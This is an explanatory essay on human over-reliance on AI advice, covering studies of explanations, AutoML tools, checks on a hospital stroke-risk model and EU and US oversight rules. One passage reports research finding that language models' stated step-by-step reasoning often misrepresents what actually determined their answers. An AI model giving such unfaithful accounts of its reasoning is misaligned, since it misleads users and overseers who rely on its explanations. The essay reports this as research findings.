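Suppose the physician goes through 100 yes-or-no cases with a system that is right in 80 of them. She accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Then

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{14}{20}=70\%,\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{80-76}{80}=5\%$$

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so she and the system together get $76+6=82$ cases right. That is slightly better than the system alone, although she missed most of its errors.

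Now suppose the tool adds explanations, and they make her readier to accept every answer, right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | about 1% |
| Cases the pair gets right | 82 | 81 |
| Cases the pair would get right if the system were right in only 60 | 69 | 63 |

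Over-reliance rises by 20 points, but the pair's score barely changes because the system is usually right. The last row applies the same acceptance rates to a worse system, such as a model whose patient population has changed since training. With that system, her new habit leads to six more wrong decisions in every hundred cases.

The difference between the two acceptance rates is also useful. Without explanations, she accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a difference of 25 points, but with explanations the difference is only about 9 points. An explanation that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones widens the difference, while one that merely persuades her raises both rates. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects with a questionnaire about trust.

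Measures of over-reliance can include mistakes that a user would have made anyway. If a user accepts 14 wrong answers from the system but would have given 6 of them herself, the system misled her in at most 8 cases. Researchers can separate these cases by asking for her own answer before showing her the system's.

### Explanations in AutoML tools

XAutoML is a program that shows what an AutoML search tried and how the resulting models behave, using score tables, feature importance and surrogate trees. Its developers tested it on 36 data scientists, domain experts and AutoML researchers. Participants answered the same questions twice, first after seeing what AutoML software usually reports (a text description of the best pipeline, its test loss and a graph of the training loss) and again after working through a series of tasks with the same results in XAutoML. Those with a background in healthcare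 worked with a model that predicts a high risk of stroke from 11 features, so they were in much the same position as the physician.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Before XAutoML | After XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| Understands how good the model is | 3.23 | 4.49 |
| Understands what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
| Has enough information to decide whether to use it | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| Would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

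These are large gains, but the study cannot show whether the extra trust was justified, because it did not compare people's trust in good models with their trust in bad ones. All participants used XAutoML second, in a session led by one of its developers, and had earlier helped decide what it should display. The developers compared their tool only with a programming notebook, so they acknowledge that simpler charts might have worked as well.

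Before they used XAutoML, people with less skill in machine learning tended to claim more understanding of the model ($r=-0.33$), though with 36 participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about $-0.6$ to zero. This is probably because beginners mistook the model's goal for its behaviour. When the interviewer asked them whether they understood what the model did, they repeated the goal of the exercise, such as "it predicts strokes". They remained convinced that the model would do its job even when the interviewer questioned this.

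XAutoML then made the domain experts more critical. Most quickly discarded the software's first proposed model after looking at its surrogate tree and scores. The developers count this as catching invalid models, but without an independent judgement of each model, some rejections could have been under-reliance. The same people reported more trust in AutoML after rejecting its first choice, which again shows how much people's attitudes can differ from their decisions.

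Domain experts learned less from the explanations about the search itself. Their agreement that they had an idea of what happened during the search rose only from 2.84 to 3.37, while data scientists' agreement rose from 2.88 to 4.19. Some participants also struggled with vocabulary, because XAutoML used the machine-learning term "recall" for what they knew as sensitivity.

Giving data scientists more information about the AutoML process also increased their trust and understanding in a controlled experiment from 2020, which defined trust as willingness to deploy a model. In a related card-sorting task, performance scores and charts mattered most to the data scientists. Most of the beginners and experienced users who tried NovaClass were also willing to deploy their models, usually because of a high score. They would presumably have been just as willing if leaked data had inflated that score.

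### Readable features and wrong advice

An explanation can only be as readable as the features it refers to. A SHAP chart might show that "tests above the class average" raised a student's predicted chance of passing. If software constructed the features, the chart might instead refer to the correlation of a line drawn through average mouse clicks.

In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (2025), Tang and Bosch asked 179 American college students to predict whether other students would pass a course. The participants saw a few facts about a student and made a prediction. They then saw a model's prediction and could reconsider, first with basic information, then with the importance of each feature, and finally with SHAP charts. Experts designed the features for some of the models, and two programs, Featuretools and TSFRESH, generated them for the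 others. The researchers chose feature sets that gave the models 70% to 75% accuracy, so differences in model quality should not explain the results.

| Average per participant | Expert features | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reactions to the advice | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Right advice rejected | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |

Each column adds up to about 12, although Tang and Bosch describe 36 rounds. The numbers can therefore be used to compare the kinds of features, but not to calculate rates of over-reliance.

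Students rejected right advice much more often when it came with TSFRESH's obscure features than with the experts' features. With the experts' features, they accepted 2.54 more pieces of right advice and 0.60 more pieces of wrong advice, a ratio of about four to one. Since the models were right roughly three times out of four, agreeing more often regardless of whether the advice was right would have added about three pieces of right advice for each wrong one. Readable features may have helped students recognise errors a little, but most of the benefit seems to come from agreeing more often.

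The warning about expert features in the paper's title is based mainly on the comparison with TSFRESH. Students accepted almost as much wrong advice with Featuretools as with expert features. Like TSFRESH, Featuretools generates features automatically, but its features were easier to understand.

With readable features, students who accepted the model's wrong advice may sometimes have reached the same conclusion on their own. When they at first disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 14% of the time with expert features and 22% of the time with Featuretools. A physician could also make the same mistake as her model. If she finds a normal blood pressure reassuring and the model also predicts lower risk from it, a chart that highlights blood pressure will look convincing even when both are wrong.

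Every participant saw explanations, so this experiment doesn't show what would have happened without them. They also had little at stake, since the best tenth earned a bonus of two dollars.

### Experiments with and without explanations

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of explanations. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, because people became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice, as in the invented example above.

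Showing people how a model works doesn't necessarily help them notice its mistakes either. In experiments with 3,800 participants, also published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see the model's simple formula, and others saw only its estimate. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. The model made large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected these errors less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

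This result casts doubt on the idea that readable models solve the problem of trust. The formula represented the model exactly, and people understood it well enough to reproduce its results, but noticing that a calculation doesn't suit the case at hand is a different skill.

Clinicians know far more about their cases than most online participants do, but explanations did not protect them either. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. They report that biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure needs the rest of the results, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. Without AI the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

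| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that the explanations neither caused the errors nor reliably helped clinicians notice them. A hospital that relied on explanations to expose a biased model would still have lost about nine points of accuracy.

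### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots can add a fluent explanation to any answer, and they usually do so without being asked. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

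In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. A physician who asks a chatbot to explain a stroke estimate in more detail may therefore become more confident in it without learning anything about whether it is right.

She also can't assume that the text describes how the chatbot reached its answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which language models' step-by-step reasoning often failed to reflect what had determined the answer. Software can at least compare a text based on SHAP values with those values, but a chatbot that explains its own answer provides no such values to check against.

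Explanations sometimes reduce trust. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbot apologies in which a chatbot showed sexist bias and then explained where the bias came from. Some participants felt that it was making excuses and blaming its training data. If a chatbot really is biased, people are right to distrust it, so researchers who count every increase in trust as a success will draw the wrong conclusion.

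### What training changes

Data scientists misread explanations too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two explanation tools, one of them SHAP, on data with planted faults, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too much. For one fault, the researchers had replaced some high earners' ages with the average age, 38, which produced a strange spike in the chart for age. Some participants found reasons why 38 might be a good age for earning money. A physician could similarly find a medical reason for a spike at one blood pressure that really came from software filling in empty fields.

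These mistakes are separate from SHAP's technical flaws, because a reader can draw the wrong conclusion about the data even from a chart that describes the model correctly.

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students taking a university course in AI with 53 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, each succeeding once and failing once, and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons for its moves in lively English, one announced each move without giving reasons, and one showed a row of unlabelled numbers.

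The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants this. Even someone who guessed what they meant couldn't learn from the numbers why one move was better than another. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, and the robot that gave reasons did best overall. The table shows how the other two compared.

| Quality | AI students preferred | People without AI knowledge preferred |
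|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Neither | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | Neither |
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Deserves a second chance | Neither | Announcements |

The AI students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that made announcements, but considered it more intelligent. Many assumed that a sound algorithm produced the numbers and that they could use the numbers to find faults later. A few worked out roughly what the numbers meant. In the other group, some people took their confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One wrote that because they could not understand the output, they "deemed it to be intelligent".

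Training therefore changed why participants trusted the numbers and, if anything, increased their trust. The participants were students and online workers, so the result may not apply to experienced specialists. Ehsan and colleagues also measured rankings and did not allow ties, so participants had to choose an order even when they saw hardly any difference. Nobody had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so the study did not directly measure over-reliance.

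Training can still help people interpret a score. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts treated an accuracy score as a general grade for a system, while data scientists asked what kinds of errors the system made. The analysts would rate the stroke model that never predicts a stroke "95%, very good", while the data scientists would find the problem by asking about its errors. There is better evidence that knowing what to ask about a score protects users than that being able to read a SHAP chart does.

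### Why people accept wrong answers

One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and trust the system's answer more without examining the reasons given. The robot results support this account, because the robots' moves were identical and only the display could have affected people's confidence. Earlier work cited by Ehsan and colleagues also supports it, since explanations with no real content still increased trust. If this account is right, better-written explanations could make over-reliance worse.

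Another possibility is that people are saving effort. Checking each reason against the case takes time, and accepting the answer takes almost none. This can be sensible. Let $q$ be the chance that the system is wrong, $s$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

$$q\,s\,L>c$$

Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and each uncaught error adds 30 minutes of work. Checking then saves $0.2\times0.5\times30=3$ minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the limit falls to 18 seconds. People therefore have little reason to check a very accurate system, and they may accept nearly all of its few errors. If the system later gets worse and they don't notice, they will keep checking it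 as rarely as before.

For a missed stroke, $L$ is much larger and checking is usually worthwhile. But the patient suffers most of the harm while the physician spends the time checking, so the physician may still check less than she should.

The student experiment doesn't fit the effort account neatly. Tang and Bosch found that people accepted the most wrong advice with expert features, even though they spent longer on those decisions (about 32 seconds, compared with 25 for TSFRESH and 23 for Featuretools). But time is a poor measure of checking, because people may have spent it reading the features that made sense to them and skipped the ones that didn't.

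The experiments may also produce some of the over-reliance they report. Participants often judge unfamiliar cases, with no way to look anything up and little to lose. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time when predicting whether a student will pass, the model is right 75% of the time, and nothing on the screen indicates when it is wrong. This person's best strategy is to accept every answer, even though that means over-reliance of 100%. Such an experiment shows that the explanations didn't help, but not that the participants were careless or would behave the same way at work.

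This objection is weaker for the clinicians, because they knew how to diagnose the patients and did better without the biased model than with it. But they were judging written cases in a survey, where they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague.

The three accounts can all be true, but they suggest different remedies. If users take explanations as a sign that the system is competent, it may help to show plainly how often it is wrong. If users trust too much because checking takes effort, checking has to become easier or carelessness has to have worse consequences, and some designers use prompts that make people think before they see the answer. If the overtrust comes from how the experiment was set up, researchers need to give participants the information and stakes they would have in practice.

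### When explanations make checking cheaper

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In some conditions the AI only named an exit, and in others it also explained its choice, for instance by highlighting a path. Following a highlighted path is much quicker than solving a hard maze from scratch, and anyone can see when the path runs through a wall.

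Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, because people could check the exit without help. Explanations that were difficult to follow lost their advantage, and people relied less on wrong answers when a bonus made accuracy more valuable. These results fit the inequality above, where a good explanation lowers $c$ or raises $s$, and a bonus raises $L$.

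A maze is unusually easy to check because the path shows whether the answer is right. The SHAP chart for a patient with a 12% risk of stroke might show that an irregular heartbeat added three points, but the physician can't tell from this whether the patient will have a stroke, or even whether three points is the right amount. Reading the chart takes time and seldom reveals an error, so $c$ goes up while $s$ stays low.

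An explanation can quickly expose a few errors. If the chart shows that an irregular heartbeat raised a patient's predicted stroke risk, and the physician knows that the patient's heartbeat is regular, she has found a mistake in the data. She can also spot a feature that staff would fill in only after a stroke, provided she knows when they fill it in. These checks work because she can compare the explanation with what she knows independently of the model.

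Sources have the same advantage in a chatbot's answer. A reader can open the cited page and see whether it supports the claim, which may be why sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim's experiment. In 2023 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed earlier experiments and similarly concluded that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer if it is to help them make better decisions than they or the AI could make alone. They found that few explanations allow this.

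### The case for giving up on explanations

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 from universities and technology companies, argue in a position paper that explaining opaque models to their users is a mistake. Their argument covers only explanations that software adds to a finished model to win or adjust users' trust. It excludes models that people can read directly, and the group accepts that explanations can help developers find faults.

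They mainly argue that an explanation that captures what a large neural network computes will be too complex for its users, while one that users can follow must leave out so much that it misrepresents the network and gives them a false sense of understanding. They therefore want domain experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and to certify the system if it passes. Users would then rely on that certificate, much as patients take paracetamol (acetaminophen) because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

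The dilemma depends partly on their definition of an explanation, which builds in Rudin's point about perfect explanations, so every explanation of an opaque model counts as unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers. For example, "This model uses the rehabilitation column" omits nearly all of the calculation, but it is true, readable and enough to make someone investigate a leak.

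In the maze experiments, the highlighted path didn't show how the AI had chosen an exit, but people could use it to reject wrong answers. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer, as long as it helps people check that answer. This supports the call by Afroogh and colleagues to put verification first, but it also weakens their case against giving users explanations at all.

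The evidence that explanations impair users' judgement is uneven, and much of it is secondhand. The clinician study shows that explanations failed to correct for a biased model, but not that they made judgement worse. People also reportedly lose trust in a system after seeing small errors, even when the errors are well explained. That is a risk of under-reliance, which needs a different remedy from over-reliance.

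The comparison with paracetamol works best for a model that one company sells to many hospitals. Paracetamol tablets are all the same, so the results of a trial apply to the next patient who takes one. The physician's AutoML model is more like a drug she mixed herself. Nobody has tested it on patients outside her own data, and a certificate for the software that built it would not cover the labels she gave it.

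## Which checks still need a person

Nobody outside the hospital has tested the physician's stroke model, so she and her colleagues have to check it before anyone relies on it. The table lists five checks in the order they come up. Software can do much of the calculation, but every check also depends on a fact or decision missing from the patient data.

| Check | Who can do it | What software can do |
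|---|---|---|
| Is the target the right one? | The domain expert alone, though she needs a specialist to choose the metric | Train for the target and metric it receives |
| Was each column known at prediction time? | The domain expert, with whoever maintains the records | Remove entries dated after the visit |
| Does the model work on data from another place or period? | A specialist, with the hospital that supplies the data | Calculate the scores |
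| Who bears its errors? | The domain expert, managers and patients | Count errors in the groups that people name |
| When must it be stopped? | A specialist drafts the rule and a manager enforces it | Watch inputs and outputs, and raise an alarm |

### The target and the columns

The physician can check her target labels without knowing any machine learning. She could pick 100 patients at random from those listed as free of stroke and read their letters from other hospitals. Suppose two of them did have a stroke. The table lists about 250 strokes among its 5,000 patients, and if 2% of the other 4,750 labels are wrong, it misses another 95. That estimate is rough, because two in 100 is consistent with anything from about 10 to over 300 missing strokes. Finding two is still a good reason to correct the labels before training a model.

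Choosing the metric is harder for a physician. In *CoAutoML*, Starkova and Howley (2026) asked 16 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to fill in the task description that an existing AutoML tool requires. None of them named a suitable metric. When asked what the model should output, one wrote "A number?" The participants worked on assigned scenarios such as house prices, so the physician would probably describe her own target better. She could also say that a missed stroke is as bad as 20 false alarms, and a specialist could turn that into a metric.

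For each column, she needs to know who fills it in, when, and whether a stroke could change what they write. She will know this for blood pressure, but for "REF_2" she may have to ask the people who run the records system, because leakage checkers examine only code. If the database stores the time of every entry, a specialist can use software to rebuild each patient's record as it stood on the day of the visit. This would remove the rehabilitation referral from the training data even if nobody suspected it. The method fails if staff backdate entries or the system overwrites old values.

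A tool can also ask its user about the columns. In CoAutoML, a language model drafts two or three assumptions about each one, such as what it means and how important it is, and the user corrects them. Four of the 16 participants tended to skip this step, even for columns they had added themselves. The datasets were simple enough that this did no harm, but someone who skipped it for "REF_2" could miss the leak.

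### Data from another place or period

If her tool lets her split the table by date, the physician could train her model on older visits and test it on newer ones herself. But her label covers the five years after a visit, so in December 2026 the newest visits she can use are from 2021. The test can't reveal changes in the clinic since then.

Testing a model on another hospital's patients usually takes a specialist. Someone has to get permission to use the records, match the columns and units, and decide what to do about any column the other hospital doesn't have. They must also leave the model and its cut-off unchanged, because adjusting either to the new patients turns the test set into a validation set. If a clinician plans to use the model only in her own clinic, testing it on that clinic's patients from a later period is more relevant.

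The number of strokes in the test data limits what she can conclude. Suppose the model misses none of them. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of a perfect result on $n$ strokes is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a perfect result one time in 20:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. For 60 strokes it gives 5%, and the exact bound is 4.9%.

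| Strokes in the test data, none missed | The true miss rate could be as high as | Patients needed if 5% have a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 40 |
| 10 | 26% | 200 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 |

If the model catches all 60 strokes in a test set of 1,200 patients, the result shows only that it misses fewer than about one stroke in 20. If it misses 3 of the 60, that upper limit rises to about 12%. For a group with only 10 strokes, such as the patients with short records, the model could catch all 10 and still miss a quarter of strokes in similar patients.

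The bound holds only for patients like those in the test. It also doesn't cover false alarms, and a model could avoid missing any strokes by flagging everyone. She can calculate a bound on false alarms the same way, using the healthy patients.

### Who bears the errors

For every thousand patients, the model that catches 35 of 50 strokes misses 15 and leads to 100 unnecessary examinations. The physician who sets the cut-off bears neither of these harms, so she shouldn't settle this check alone. She can explain what a missed stroke or an extra scan means for a patient. The manager has to decide whether the clinic can examine 135 people in every thousand, and patients can say which risks they would accept.

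Counting errors by group requires data on who belongs to each group, and hospitals in the European Union have been wary of using ethnicity and other sensitive data, even to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this easier by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Organisations that use AI systems may now process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The rule does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

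### When to stop the model

The hospital should set its stopping rule before it starts using the model, because afterwards people may find reasons to keep using it. Suppose the model missed 30% of strokes in testing, and the hospital decides to suspend it if it misses 10 or more of the next 20. If the miss rate is still 30%, the hospital has about a 5% chance of suspending the model needlessly in one such review, and about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five. If the miss rate has doubled to 60%, the hospital has an 87% chance of suspending the model in a single review.

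A rule based on strokes is slow, because if 1,000 patients have 50 strokes between them in five years, 20 strokes take about two years to occur. Software can track signs that appear sooner, such as a change in the share of empty blood-pressure fields or in the share of patients flagged. The model flagged 13.5% of the test patients. In a month with 400 visits, chance alone would rarely move that figure outside 10% to 17%, so a month at 20% would justify an alarm. A steady share does not prove that the model still works, because it could be flagging the wrong people.

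Successful treatment can also make a model look worse. Suppose 20 patients would have a stroke without treatment, and the model flags 14 and misses 6. If treatment prevents half of the strokes in the flagged group, 13 strokes still occur, including the 6 the model missed. Its measured miss rate rises from 30% to 46%, although its predictions are as good as before. A physician applying the rule on her own might suspend a model that was helping her patients, so she needs a specialist to design the monitoring. She also needs someone with the authority to switch the model off.

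### Making people think before they see the advice

These checks apply to the model as a whole. Once it is in use, someone still has to notice when it is wrong about a particular patient, and designers have tried several ways to help them do this.

One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to make users think before they see its advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who used suggestions from a simulated AI to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. In one version, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another they had to wait for it, and in a third they had to click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater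 for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

The physician could write down her own estimate of a patient's risk before the software shows 12%. If she had expected 3%, the difference would be a reason to look again. Writing down an estimate takes time with every patient, including the many for whom the model is right, and users tend to look for ways around steps they dislike. An experiment about meals also can't show how busy clinicians would behave after months of use.

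Warnings may also help. *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) cites research on hiring in which people who knew that a system could make mistakes reviewed its advice more thoroughly. It also cites a review which found that both experts and novices rely too much on automated advice, and that novices do so more.

### More or less automation

De Vries, Franke and Schrills tested whether novices and experts need different levels of automation. Eleven doctors and ten medical students diagnosed broken forearms in children with two versions of a simulated system. One version recommended a diagnosis and treatment, with explanations to support them. The other left the choice to the user and gave feedback on the options they wanted to compare. The cases were real, but doctors wrote the system's output and made it wrong in 3 of the 12.

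The effect of the version did not differ significantly between doctors and students on any measure. The largest performance difference was in cases with wrong advice (a medium effect, with $p=0.21$). De Vries and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less automation hurt the students more. A sample of 21 is far too small to confirm this, and the published results are inconsistent about which version the differences favour. The idea is plausible, since comparing several diagnoses requires knowing what to look for, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing one design over another.

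### Test cases written by novices

CoAutoML lets novices say what they want without technical terms. The user uploads a table, corrects the assumptions about its columns, and writes at least two test cases, each with some inputs and the expected answer. Language models infer the target, the task and the metric from these examples and describe the task in plain language for the user to confirm. After training, the screen shows the model's answer next to the expected one. Qian Yang and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018, after finding that non-experts usually start with data instead of a defined problem and rely too heavily on accuracy.

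Fifteen of the 16 participants trained a model, and a system error stopped the other. They took a median of just under ten minutes after uploading the data. One participant said that the metrics hadn't meant much but that seeing the expected and predicted answers together made the result much clearer.

The test cases were a weak check on the models. Few participants wrote more than the required two, and a model that gets two cases right could still be wrong most of the time, as the table of bounds shows. Some participants seem to have copied their cases from the dataset, so the model may have trained on the same rows. Three participants thought the test cases were the training data.

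The summary of the task did not prevent every mistake either. One participant, who had programming experience, set up the tool to predict a student's exam score instead of the assigned letter grade. The four other models built from that dataset got the grade right only 39% of the time. Across the study, participants' median confidence that they could do machine learning with the tool was 6 out of 7.

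Starkova and Howley's study had no control group, so it doesn't show that writing test cases helped. Writing them looks more useful for clarifying the target than for measuring quality. A physician who has to write down what she expects for a particular patient may notice that she hasn't decided whether a minor stroke counts.

### Human-centred AutoML

Lindauer and colleagues want AutoML tools to involve people throughout the process. They criticise "press-the-button-once" systems that return a single finished design, because users often discover what they need only when they discuss intermediate results with others. The physician might look at a first model and realise that it uses a blood test her clinic can't run on the day of the visit. The kind of tool they propose would let her rule out that test in plain language and continue the search.

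They also want tools to search for several goals at once, such as accuracy, fairness and readability. The physician could then choose between an ensemble that catches 36 of 50 strokes and a single tree that catches 34. The software can find both models, but she has to decide whether having a model she can read is worth missing two more strokes.

Lindauer and colleagues, who are arguing for a research programme, acknowledge that this takes up people's time but predict that combining human knowledge with efficient search will not use more resources overall. More interaction also widens the generalisation gap, because each time the physician rejects a model on its validation score, it adds another round of selection.

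### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are certain regulated products or parts of them. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work.

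The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This rules out, for example, appointing a nurse who has no training in the system or no power to overrule it. The Act doesn't require a degree in machine learning or set a minimum for how many errors the person must be able to catch. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health,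 safety or fundamental rights.

A user of AutoML can easily become a provider. Using a self-built model counts as putting it into service, even if nobody pays for it, so a hospital that builds a high-risk model for its own clinic is normally both provider and deployer. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer of someone else's system also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought a bed-planning tool and then used it to decide on treatment could fall under the last condition.

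The Omnibus gives new providers of this kind more help. The original provider must tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this duty, so a physician who uses such a tool may get no help from its developers.

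Most of this is not yet in force. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14, 25 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the duty that already applies to ordinary users of AI is Article 4, on training staff. The Omnibus weakened it, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

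Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an unchanged stroke model for years without meeting these duties. This gives it a reason to put off redesigning an outdated model.

### Medical devices and banks

EU law treats software meant to predict disease as a medical device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by an outside body, and that requirement generally makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients can avoid the outside assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Its model may then also fall outside the high-risk class. The physician should ask the hospital's lawyers about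 this before anyone uses her model.

The oversight rules for devices may also change again. By August 2027 the European Union has to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit some of the AI Act's requirements for those devices, including Article 14 but not Article 26.

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A scoring table with published evidence behind each item comes much closer to meeting this condition than a large ensemble with a SHAP chart, which is unlikely to meet it.

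In 2011, guidance for American banks on checking their models called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the two other federal bank regulators issued the same text. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes its approach as risk-based.

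RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as stating that the revised guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not following it. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones. It would therefore cover an AutoML model that scores loan applications. If an agent wrote the code for that model, the guidance would presumably cover the model but not the agent.

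### Oversight as a formality

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame from the agencies and companies that chose a system to the employee who failed to correct it.

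The evidence on over-reliance supports his first point. The clinicians who worked with a biased model lost about ten points of accuracy, whether or not they saw explanations. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, economics researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Another IAPP article describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume this is enough.

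*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies a related weakness in the law. Under the Act, providers are supposed to make users aware of automation bias, but software design and working conditions also cause it, and the deployer controls many of those conditions. For example, a clinic that gives a physician two minutes per patient can make any on-screen warning ineffective. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily establish whether a user was aware of the bias when she accepted a wrong answer.

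An overseer can even make results worse. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the overseer corrects, and $w$ the share of right answers that she wrongly overrules. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she improves the results only if

$$(1-a)\,c>a\,w$$

Suppose a doctor checking a model's stroke diagnoses corrects 30% of its wrong answers and overrules 5% of its right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, she corrects six errors in every hundred cases and adds four. If it is right 95% of the time, she corrects one or two and adds almost five. She reduces the total number of errors only when the model's accuracy is below about 86%. Above that, she could still be useful if the errors she corrects are mostly missed strokes and a missed stroke is much worse than a false alarm.

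One reply to Green is that he is mainly concerned with people who review individual decisions, while much useful oversight happens before anyone uses the model. The physician already knows that staff fill in the rehabilitation column after a stroke, so she can flag it without having to spot a wrong prediction, as long as she has enough time to go through the columns.

Defenders of the Act can also point to Article 26, under which a hospital would be breaking the law if it appointed someone without the training or authority to intervene. The hospital could not then simply blame that person. This protection depends on how regulators interpret "necessary competence", and Green's objection still holds if they accept a certificate from a one-hour course.

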